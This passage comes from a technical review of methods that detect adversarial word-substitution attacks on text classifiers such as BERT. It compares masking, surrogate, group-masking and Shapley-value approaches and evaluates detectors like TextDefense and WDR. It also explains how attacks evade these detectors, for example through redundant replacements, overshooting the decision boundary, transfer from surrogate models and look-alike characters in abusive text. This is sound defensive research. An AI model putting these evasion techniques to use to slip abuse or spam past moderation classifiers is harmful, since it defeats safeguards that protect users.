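Chen and Liu summarise this as a 75% gain in efficiency for a 1% drop in success. The 1% drop is an average. Success fell by ten points on the long IMDB reviews, where the reduction in queries was largest, and rose by eight on AG News. The low query counts also depend on attacking many texts, because the model must still be queried about each word the first time it appears.

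Reusing a word's score across texts loses what a defender most needs to know, which is how the word affects the classification of a particular text. "Silly" would get the same score in the attacked film review, where its effect depends on "tough", as in a genuine review of a silly film. Reused scores could help identify the words a classifier generally associates with each class, but not what an attacker did to a particular text. This problem would probably be worse for BERT than for the classifiers Chen and Liu tested, because BERT computes each word's vector from the whole sentence.

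A defender can also leave the sentence as it is and score its words with a small surrogate model instead of the victim classifier. Shen and colleagues recommend training a surrogate when the victim is very large, and cite their finding that TextDefense can detect attacks made on a different model. In that experiment, however, they made the attacks on surrogates and ran the detector on the victim. A defender who uses a surrogate does the reverse, running the detector on the surrogate to find attacks made on the victim, and those attacks may not fool the surrogate at all.

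Attacks made on one model often fail to fool another. In Shen and colleagues' tests, 50% to 78% of attacks carried over. In Li and colleagues' tests on IMDB, other models still correctly classified 71% to 87% of the reviews that BERT-Attack had altered. If the surrogate classifies the altered text correctly, it has made no error to trace to a word, and "tough" may look harmless. Disagreement between the two models could help to detect an attack, but it would not identify the changed words, and two models also disagree about some unaltered texts.

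### Masking groups before single words

Another way to save runs is to mask several words at once and look more closely only where the confidence drops. Suppose a defender divides n words into groups of s, masks each group in turn, and then scores every word in the d groups that cause a large drop. Apart from the run on the full text, this takes

n/s + d × s

runs. The total is smallest when s is the square root of n/d, which gives about 2√(nd) runs. For a 157-word review with one suspicious group, that is 25 runs with groups of about 12 or 13 words. With six suspicious groups, the best size is about five words, and the total rises to 61. Searching for pairs of changed words is much more expensive, because a 157-word review has 12,246 possible pairs.

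Attacks that rank sentences before words, such as TextBugger, use the same idea. For a defender, it also assumes that masking a group with a changed word causes a larger drop than masking a group without one. Masking a group of ordinary opinion words can also cause a large drop, which wastes model calls. A changed word can be missed if changed words in other groups keep the label wrong. Masking more words at once also disturbs the classifier more, as Pham and colleagues found when they deleted half the words of a text.

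How much this matters depends on the classifier. GradMLMD's developers compared it, without the refilling step, with GradMask, which hides several words together. They report that masking one word at a time was 6.3 points more accurate on average. Separating their results by classifier gives a different picture:

| Victim classifier | One word at a time | Several words together |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.5% | 91.8% |
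| Convolutional network | 89.2% | 76.3% |

These are average accuracies over AG News and IMDB and four attacks. With BERT, masking words together detected attacks as well as masking them one at a time, and needed only two runs of the classifier. Single masks did better only with the convolutional network. Neither column measures how well the changed words are located, and a single drop for several masked words doesn't show which of them caused it.

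### When a service returns only labels

Without confidence scores, masking a word shows only whether the label changes. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues point out that deleting one word rarely changes the label, so an attacker cannot rank words this way. Masking is more useful to a defender, because attacked texts tend to lie close to the decision boundary, where a single word is more likely to change the label. In the film review, for example, masking either "tough" or "silly" changes it.

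Detection still works well when the classifier returns only labels, and MLMD reached about 96% accuracy on AG News this way. Localisation is affected more, because every word whose masking changes the label ties for first place. With MLMD, these can be more than half of the words in an attacked news item.

LimeAttack breaks such ties by masking random groups of words. For a text of n words, it works as follows:

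1. Make n copies of the text, each with a random set of words masked.
2. Ask the classifier for the label of each copy.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the label from which words are present, with one weight per word.
4. Rank the words by their weights.

Suppose a defender used this on the film review, masking each word with a probability of one half, and that only "tough" and "silly" affected the label. Copies without "tough" would always be negative. Copies with "tough" would be negative only when "silly" was masked, which is half the time. That difference of 50 percentage points would give "tough" a large weight, and "silly" would get the same weight. "Absolutely" would get a weight near zero, because copies with and without it would be negative equally often.

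The ranking takes about as many runs as the ordinary leave-one-out method but contains less information, because it fits n + 1 numbers to only n yes-or-no answers. The fit therefore includes a penalty that favours models with few non-zero weights. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues allowed their attack 100 queries per text, and ranking an average Yelp review would take more. When confidence scores were available, they found that the ranking had no significant advantage over deleting words one at a time.

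### Long documents and large language models

The timings by Zhu and colleagues and by Tuck and Verma are for BERT and RoBERTa, which are both small by current standards. The computation needed for a classifier built on a large language model has to be estimated from the formula. A model with 7 billion parameters does roughly 80 times as much arithmetic per token as the usual BERT and can accept much longer texts. Scoring every word of a 10,000-word document takes 10,001 runs, in which the model processes at least 100 million tokens. A customer who pays by the token would pay about 10,000 times the price of classifying the document once.

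In models that process text from left to right, unlike in BERT, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Masking a word therefore leaves all earlier vectors unchanged, so an operator can store those results and recompute only from the masked word onward. This gives exactly the same scores with about half the computation, because the recomputed part is on average half the text.

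Grouping saves far more on long documents. If a 10,000-word document has 500 sentences of 20 words each, masking whole sentences takes 500 runs. Scoring each word in the ten most suspicious sentences takes another 200. With the run on the unmasked text, the total is 701 runs instead of 10,001. The defender still gets a ranking of individual words, but only within those ten sentences.

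## When masking one word at a time fails

The last premise of the argument for masking is that testing words one at a time is enough. That depends on how the attacker's replacements work together.

### Two changed words

Suppose an attacker has replaced two words, A and B. The table gives the classifier's confidence in the wrong class in two invented cases. In one, the wrong class needs both replacements, and in the other, either is enough:

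| Words masked | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| A | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When the model predicts the wrong class only if both words are present, each word scores 0.75 and a defender finds them easily. Masking either word undoes nearly the whole attack, so the scores add up to 1.50 even though masking both lowers the confidence by only 0.80. This happens with "tough" and "silly" in the film review.

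When either changed word is enough to fool the classifier, masking A alone lowers its confidence by 0.02 and masking B alone lowers it by 0.03, but masking both lowers it by 0.85. Both words would rank below an untouched word like "absolutely". Measuring confidence in log-odds doesn't help much, because masking A lowers it by only 0.4, while masking both words lowers it by 5.1.

The whole text would also look clean if several replacements each pointed to the wrong class, because they give the same flat list of scores that Shen and colleagues found in clean texts with several words pointing to the right class.

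The interaction between two words is the drop from masking both minus the sum of the drops from masking each alone. It is −0.70 when the model predicts the wrong class only if both words are present, and 0.80 when either word is enough. A leave-one-out ranking can't measure this interaction because it never masks two words together.

### Why stopping early helps the defender

*Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) describes the usual attack as a search program that keeps replacing words until the classifier's label changes. The classifier still gave the right label just before the last replacement, so putting that one original word back would restore the right label. Masking the word isn't the same as restoring it, but often has a similar effect. Undoing any one of the earlier replacements is not guaranteed to restore the right label.

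For example, suppose the classifier starts with a margin of 4.0 in favour of the true class, each replacement shifts the margin by a fixed amount, and masking a replaced word undoes its whole shift. The first three replacements shift the margin by 0.5, 2.5 and 2.0. The margin falls to 3.5 and then to 1.0, and the third replacement takes it to 1.0 in favour of the wrong class, where a standard attack stops. An attacker who wanted more confidence could add two more replacements, each worth 1.5, and reach a margin of 4.0 for the wrong class. The leave-one-out scores would be:

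| Replacement | Shift in margin | Score if the attack stops after three | Score after five |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Second | 2.5 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Third | 2.0 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | | 0.06 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | | 0.06 |

After the attack replaces three words, masking the second or third restores the right label, but masking the first does not, since the attack would have succeeded without it. After it replaces five, no single mask restores the label, and the highest score is 0.16.

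The scores shrink because the confidence has risen from 0.73 to 0.98, where softmax flattens. A defender who reads logits would still see the full shift of 2.5 for the second replacement. The score of an untouched word worth 0.5 in logits also falls, from 0.11 to 0.01, so a detector that relies on confidence loses the general sensitivity to masking that marks an attacked text.

Masking one word at a time fails when the attacker has made more changes than it takes to produce the wrong label. High confidence in the wrong label is not enough to cause this failure. In the attacked film review, the true class has a probability of only 0.02, yet masking either "tough" or "silly" restores the right label, because neither word has much effect without the other.

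### TextDefense against more confident attacks

Shen and colleagues tested what happens when attacks continue past the decision boundary. They ran TextBugger (which mixes misspellings with word replacements), TextFooler and PWWS, and counted an attack as successful only if the true class's confidence fell below a target. As they lowered the target from 0.20 to 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, TextDefense's average AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.83, 0.75 and 0.64, the last of which they describe as almost unusable.

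The attacks also became less successful and less readable. Each cell below gives the value at a target of 0.20, then at 0.02:

| Attack | AUC of TextDefense | Attacks that succeeded | Words changed | Texts with acceptable grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 0.89, 0.60 | 67%, 30% | 35%, 41% | 46%, 22% |
| TextFooler | 0.93, 0.66 | 93%, 76% | 13%, 23% | 42%, 22% |
| PWWS | 0.91, 0.67 | 87%, 57% | 11%, 16% | 44%, 33% |

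A separate language model judged the grammar. Shen and colleagues reply that a text with 41% of its words changed is no longer properly adversarial, because a reader would notice. This answer is good for TextBugger but weaker for PWWS, which changed 16% of the words and still succeeded on more than half of the texts. BERT-Attack changes a similar share of the words in an ordinary attack on a news item.

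For TextFooler and PWWS, they add that most of the altered texts no longer mean the same thing. In one product review, PWWS changed "Great product!" to "Bully product!" and "work perfectly" to "work dead". However, in the four examples they print, the true class still has a confidence of 0.13 to 0.19. These examples illustrate the mildest target, at which TextDefense still worked well, so we can learn little from them about the texts it failed to detect.

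The test also leaves out BERT-Attack, the most fluent attack. In a separate experiment with ordinary attacks, 82% of BERT-Attack's texts had acceptable grammar, compared with 30% of DeepWordBug's. TextDefense's AUC on BERT-Attack was 0.85, the lowest of the five attacks. Poor grammar may therefore be less of an obstacle to a confident attack than the table suggests.

### Attackers who know about the detector

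In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and tries to avoid it. Shen and colleagues ran nine existing attacks against a classifier protected by TextDefense, allowing each to change at most 20% of the words. At the strictest threshold, 75% of the texts withstood all nine attacks, and at the loosest, 45% did. Without the defence, only 8.2% did. TextFooler's success rate fell from 83% to 11% at the strictest threshold and 37% at the loosest.

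These figures have to be read together with the false alarm rate, because a detector that flagged every text would withstand every attack. The strictest threshold wrongly flags 17% of clean texts.

The limit on how many words an attack may change also matters. Shen and colleagues compare TextDefense with two methods that train the classifier to resist attacks. TextFooler succeeded on 60% of texts protected by TextDefense, and on 83% and 87% of texts with the other two defences. The 60% is about twice the 31% that they report for the same threshold in the nine-attack test. The two results cannot come from the same experiment, although they are presented that way. TextBugger changed an average of 42% of the words in the comparison, so the 20% limit evidently did not apply there. Someone posting abuse or spam has no fixed limit, and may care less about awkward wording than a researcher does.

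The 75% is also an upper bound on robustness, since adding a tenth attack to the test could lower it but not raise it. All nine attacks were general-purpose, and none was designed to evade TextDefense. The results with more confident attacks suggest that a purpose-built attack would do better. A stronger test would have people design attacks against TextDefense and report the share of texts that withstood them at a fixed false positive rate.

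Mosca and colleagues left adaptive attacks on WDR to future work. They warn that detectors like theirs could prompt new attacks that do not depend on a few words to change the logits.

### Short texts with one honest clue

Masking can fail in the opposite way on a short text, by giving a high score to a word that nobody changed. Suppose a reviewer writes "a dull film" and the classifier labels it negative with a confidence of 0.97. Masking "dull" leaves "a [MASK] film", which contains no opinion, so the confidence might fall to 0.50, giving "dull" a score of 0.47.

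Now suppose another reviewer wrote "a charming film" and an attacker replaced "charming" with a word that the classifier wrongly treats as negative, also with a confidence of 0.97. Masking the substitute again leaves "a [MASK] film", so the substitute also scores 0.47, and no threshold can separate the first reviewer's word from the attacker's. In a long review, the remaining words would usually fit the reviewer's own word and conflict with a substitute.

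The short reviews on which WDR gave so many false alarms are single sentences from Rotten Tomatoes. Mosca and colleagues attacked them not only with PWWS but also with BAE and IGA, a genetic attack that repeatedly mutates altered texts and keeps the most effective ones. They used detectors trained on IMDB reviews or AG News items. The last column below is calculated from their figures, assuming that their F1 is an average over clean and attacked texts:

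| Training texts | Attack | F1 | Attacks caught | Clean sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | PWWS | 74.1% | 85.1% | 36% |
| IMDB | IGA | 70.4% | 90.2% | 47% |
| IMDB | BAE | 68.5% | 82.2% | 44% |
| AG News | PWWS | 75.8% | 78.5% | 27% |
| AG News | IGA | 73.7% | 85.4% | 37% |
| AG News | BAE | 71.0% | 75.2% | 33% |

The detector still catches most attacks, because removing a changed word usually restores the right label. The low F1 comes mainly from false alarms. Training on the shorter AG News items reduced false alarms, but the detector also caught fewer attacks.

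FGWS uses word frequency to detect attacks, rather than ranking words by their effect on the classifier. Its F1 on the PWWS attacks was 78.9%, slightly higher than WDR's, but it caught only 18.5% of BAE's attacks, whose substitutes come from a language model and are often common words. Neither method is reliable on its own for short texts.

### Attacks made on another model

An attacker who cannot query the victim classifier may build the attack on a surrogate model, hoping it also fools the victim. The stopping rule then no longer helps the defender, because the last replacement was necessary to change the surrogate's label, but the victim's label may have changed after the first one. In that case, every later replacement adds redundant evidence for the wrong class. Other replacements may have no effect on the victim, and those score near zero even though the attacker changed them.

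Shen and colleagues tested TextDefense on the transferred attacks that fooled the victim. Across 12 combinations of victim, surrogate and attack on product and business reviews, the AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 and averaged 0.88, compared with an average of 0.96 for attacks made directly on the victim.

They also sent transferred attacks to three online sentiment classifiers whose internals they could not see. Only 13% to 38% of the attacks succeeded, and TextDefense detected the successful ones with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.95. Detection therefore gets worse but still works. These results do not show how highly the changed words ranked, but the reasoning above suggests that localisation would get worse by more than detection does.

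### Misspellings and look-alike characters

Mosca and colleagues argue that a misspelled word that changes the label must have a large effect on the classifier, as a harmful synonym does. However, they designed WDR for whole-word replacements and did not test it on misspellings. TextDefense's results support their argument for detection, with an AUC of 0.96 on DeepWordBug's misspellings.

Misspellings do seem to leave a different pattern of reactions, however. Tuck and Verma trained GPS on one attack and tested it on others. The F1 scores were:

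| Trained on | Tested on DeepWordBug | Tested on TextFooler | Tested on BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0.943 | 0.875 | 0.649 |
| TextFooler | 0.915 | 0.904 | 0.839 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.862 | 0.875 | 0.844 |

A detector trained only on DeepWordBug's misspellings does badly on BERT-Attack's fluent substitutes, but one trained on BERT-Attack works fairly well on misspellings. Tuck and Verma's explanation is that DeepWordBug is the weakest of the three attacks and its texts are easier to recognise. An operator who can train on only one type of attack should therefore prefer the subtler one.

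A dictionary lookup can usually find a misspelled word with much less computation than masking. In one abusive tweet, TextBugger replaced the letter k in a swear word with the Greek letter kappa. A program that looks for words mixing two alphabets would find this change without running the classifier. Shen and colleagues call a spell-checker crucial for classifiers of abusive comments, even when TextDefense is used.

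### Replacements that change the right answer

The classifier correctly labels some texts that are counted as successful attacks, so there is no error to trace to a changed word. Shen and colleagues found many of these texts among the abusive comments that TextDefense missed. In one example from a collection of attacked comments, TextFooler changed "that was my stupid sister" to "that was my farcical sister", and the classifier went from 75% confident that the comment was toxic to 97% confident that it was not. Masking "farcical" leaves "that was my [MASK] sister", which is just as harmless, so the changed word would probably score near zero.

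PWWS also replaced ordinary words such as "made" and "know" with obscenities. Masking the obscenity should cause a large drop, but it would do the same if the original writer had used the word. TextDefense also associates one high score among many near zero with clean texts, which may be why it missed these attacks.

The distinction is often unclear. Shen and colleagues list "worst" changed to "tough" among the PWWS replacements in film reviews that TextDefense missed. They regard this as turning a negative word into a neutral one. Mosca and colleagues use the same replacement in their main example of an adversarial text, where it works as an attack only because the rest of the review is still clearly negative.

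Shen and colleagues conclude that TextDefense remains effective against "real" adversarial texts. They may be right about many of the misses, but they acknowledge that no existing method measures how much a sentence's meaning has changed. Without such a measure, they could excuse almost any miss by saying that the text's meaning had changed. A fairer test would have people label the altered texts without seeing the originals, and then exclude every text whose correct label had changed.

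### Masking pairs of words

If two changed words can each keep the wrong label in place, masking them together exposes both. The score of a pair is

s(i, j) = p(y | x) − p(y | x₋ᵢⱼ)

where x₋ᵢⱼ is the text with words i and j masked. For the two words in the earlier example that were each enough, this is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85.

A text of n words has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of words, which is 946 for a 44-word news item and 12,880 for a 161-word IMDB review. In the timings by Zhu and colleagues, BERT took about 3.6 milliseconds per news item, so scoring every pair would take about 3.4 seconds, compared with 0.16 seconds in total for scoring each word on its own. An IMDB review would take at least 47 seconds.

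Masking pairs also fails when any one of three changed words is enough to keep the label wrong. Masking two leaves the third in place, so every pair scores near zero. Searching all groups of three takes 13,244 runs for the news item and 682,640 for the review. BERT-Attack changes about six words in an average Yelp review, although some of these changes may have little effect.

More tests also produce more false alarms. If each pair of words in a clean news item had an independent 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, 61% of clean items would have at least one false alarm, compared with about 4% if single words were tested at the same rate. The real risk could be higher, because a clean review often has two strong opinion words that together support its label.

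A faster search masks the highest-scoring word, leaves it masked, and scores the remaining words again. This takes 88 runs for a 44-word text. It finds the pair in the example if it masks A or B first, because the other word then scores more than 0.8. But A and B initially score only 0.02 and 0.03, so an unchanged word could easily score higher and be masked first.

### Shapley values

Shapley values take account of every combination of words, not only pairs. They come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Here the members are the words and the winnings are the classifier's confidence. Let v(S) be its confidence in the predicted class when it sees only the words in a set S and all the others are masked. The Shapley value of word i in a text of n words is

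φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain word i, and |S| is the number of words in S. The second bracket is the rise in confidence when we add word i to S. The first bracket is a weight equal to the chance that exactly the words in S come before word i in a random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average rise in confidence from revealing word i when we reveal the words one by one in random order. The leave-one-out score is the rise in confidence when word i comes last, which has a weight of only 1/n in the sum.

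With two words, A comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half. Treating the rest of the text as always visible, its value is

φ(A) = ½ [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

If either word is enough for the wrong class, v(A) is 0.92, the confidence with only B masked, and v(B) is 0.93. The value of A is then ½ (0.92 − 0.10) + ½ (0.95 − 0.93) = 0.42. The two cases compare as follows:

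| Case | Leave-one-out score of A | Leave-one-out score of B | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Either is enough | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

The Shapley values are high in both cases, and they always add up to the total change in confidence, which is 0.80 in the first case and 0.85 in the second.

There are usually too many combinations of words to test them all. *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022), a survey, points out that M features have 2^M subsets, which is about 18 trillion for a 44-word news item. The survey describes SHAP, a family of methods that estimates Shapley values instead of computing them from every subset. One version, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model to the classifier's output, as LIME does.

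Another approach is to sample random orders. Each order of a 44-word text needs 43 partly masked copies, so 100 orders take about 4,300 runs, nearly a hundred times as many as a leave-one-out ranking. The estimates would also be rough. When either word is enough, A raises the confidence by 0.82 in half of the orders and by 0.02 in the other half, so the average over 100 orders would typically be off by about 0.04.

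A defender could use fewer runs by calculating Shapley values only for a shortlist of tokens. RTD-Guard's separate model picks out five suspicious tokens, which can be masked or left visible in 32 combinations, so 32 runs give their exact Shapley values when the rest of the text stays visible. Any changed word left off the shortlist would get no value and could still keep the label wrong.

Shapley values correct for words that duplicate each other's effect, but they don't distinguish an attacker's words from the writer's own. In "a dull film", "dull" would get nearly all the credit for the negative label. Most combinations in a full calculation also hide many words at once, so the classifier's confidence on them may be unreliable.

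Mosca and colleagues cite an earlier detector that uses patterns in Shapley values to find attacked images. But in their own work on text, they use SHAP only to examine how their detector classifies inputs.
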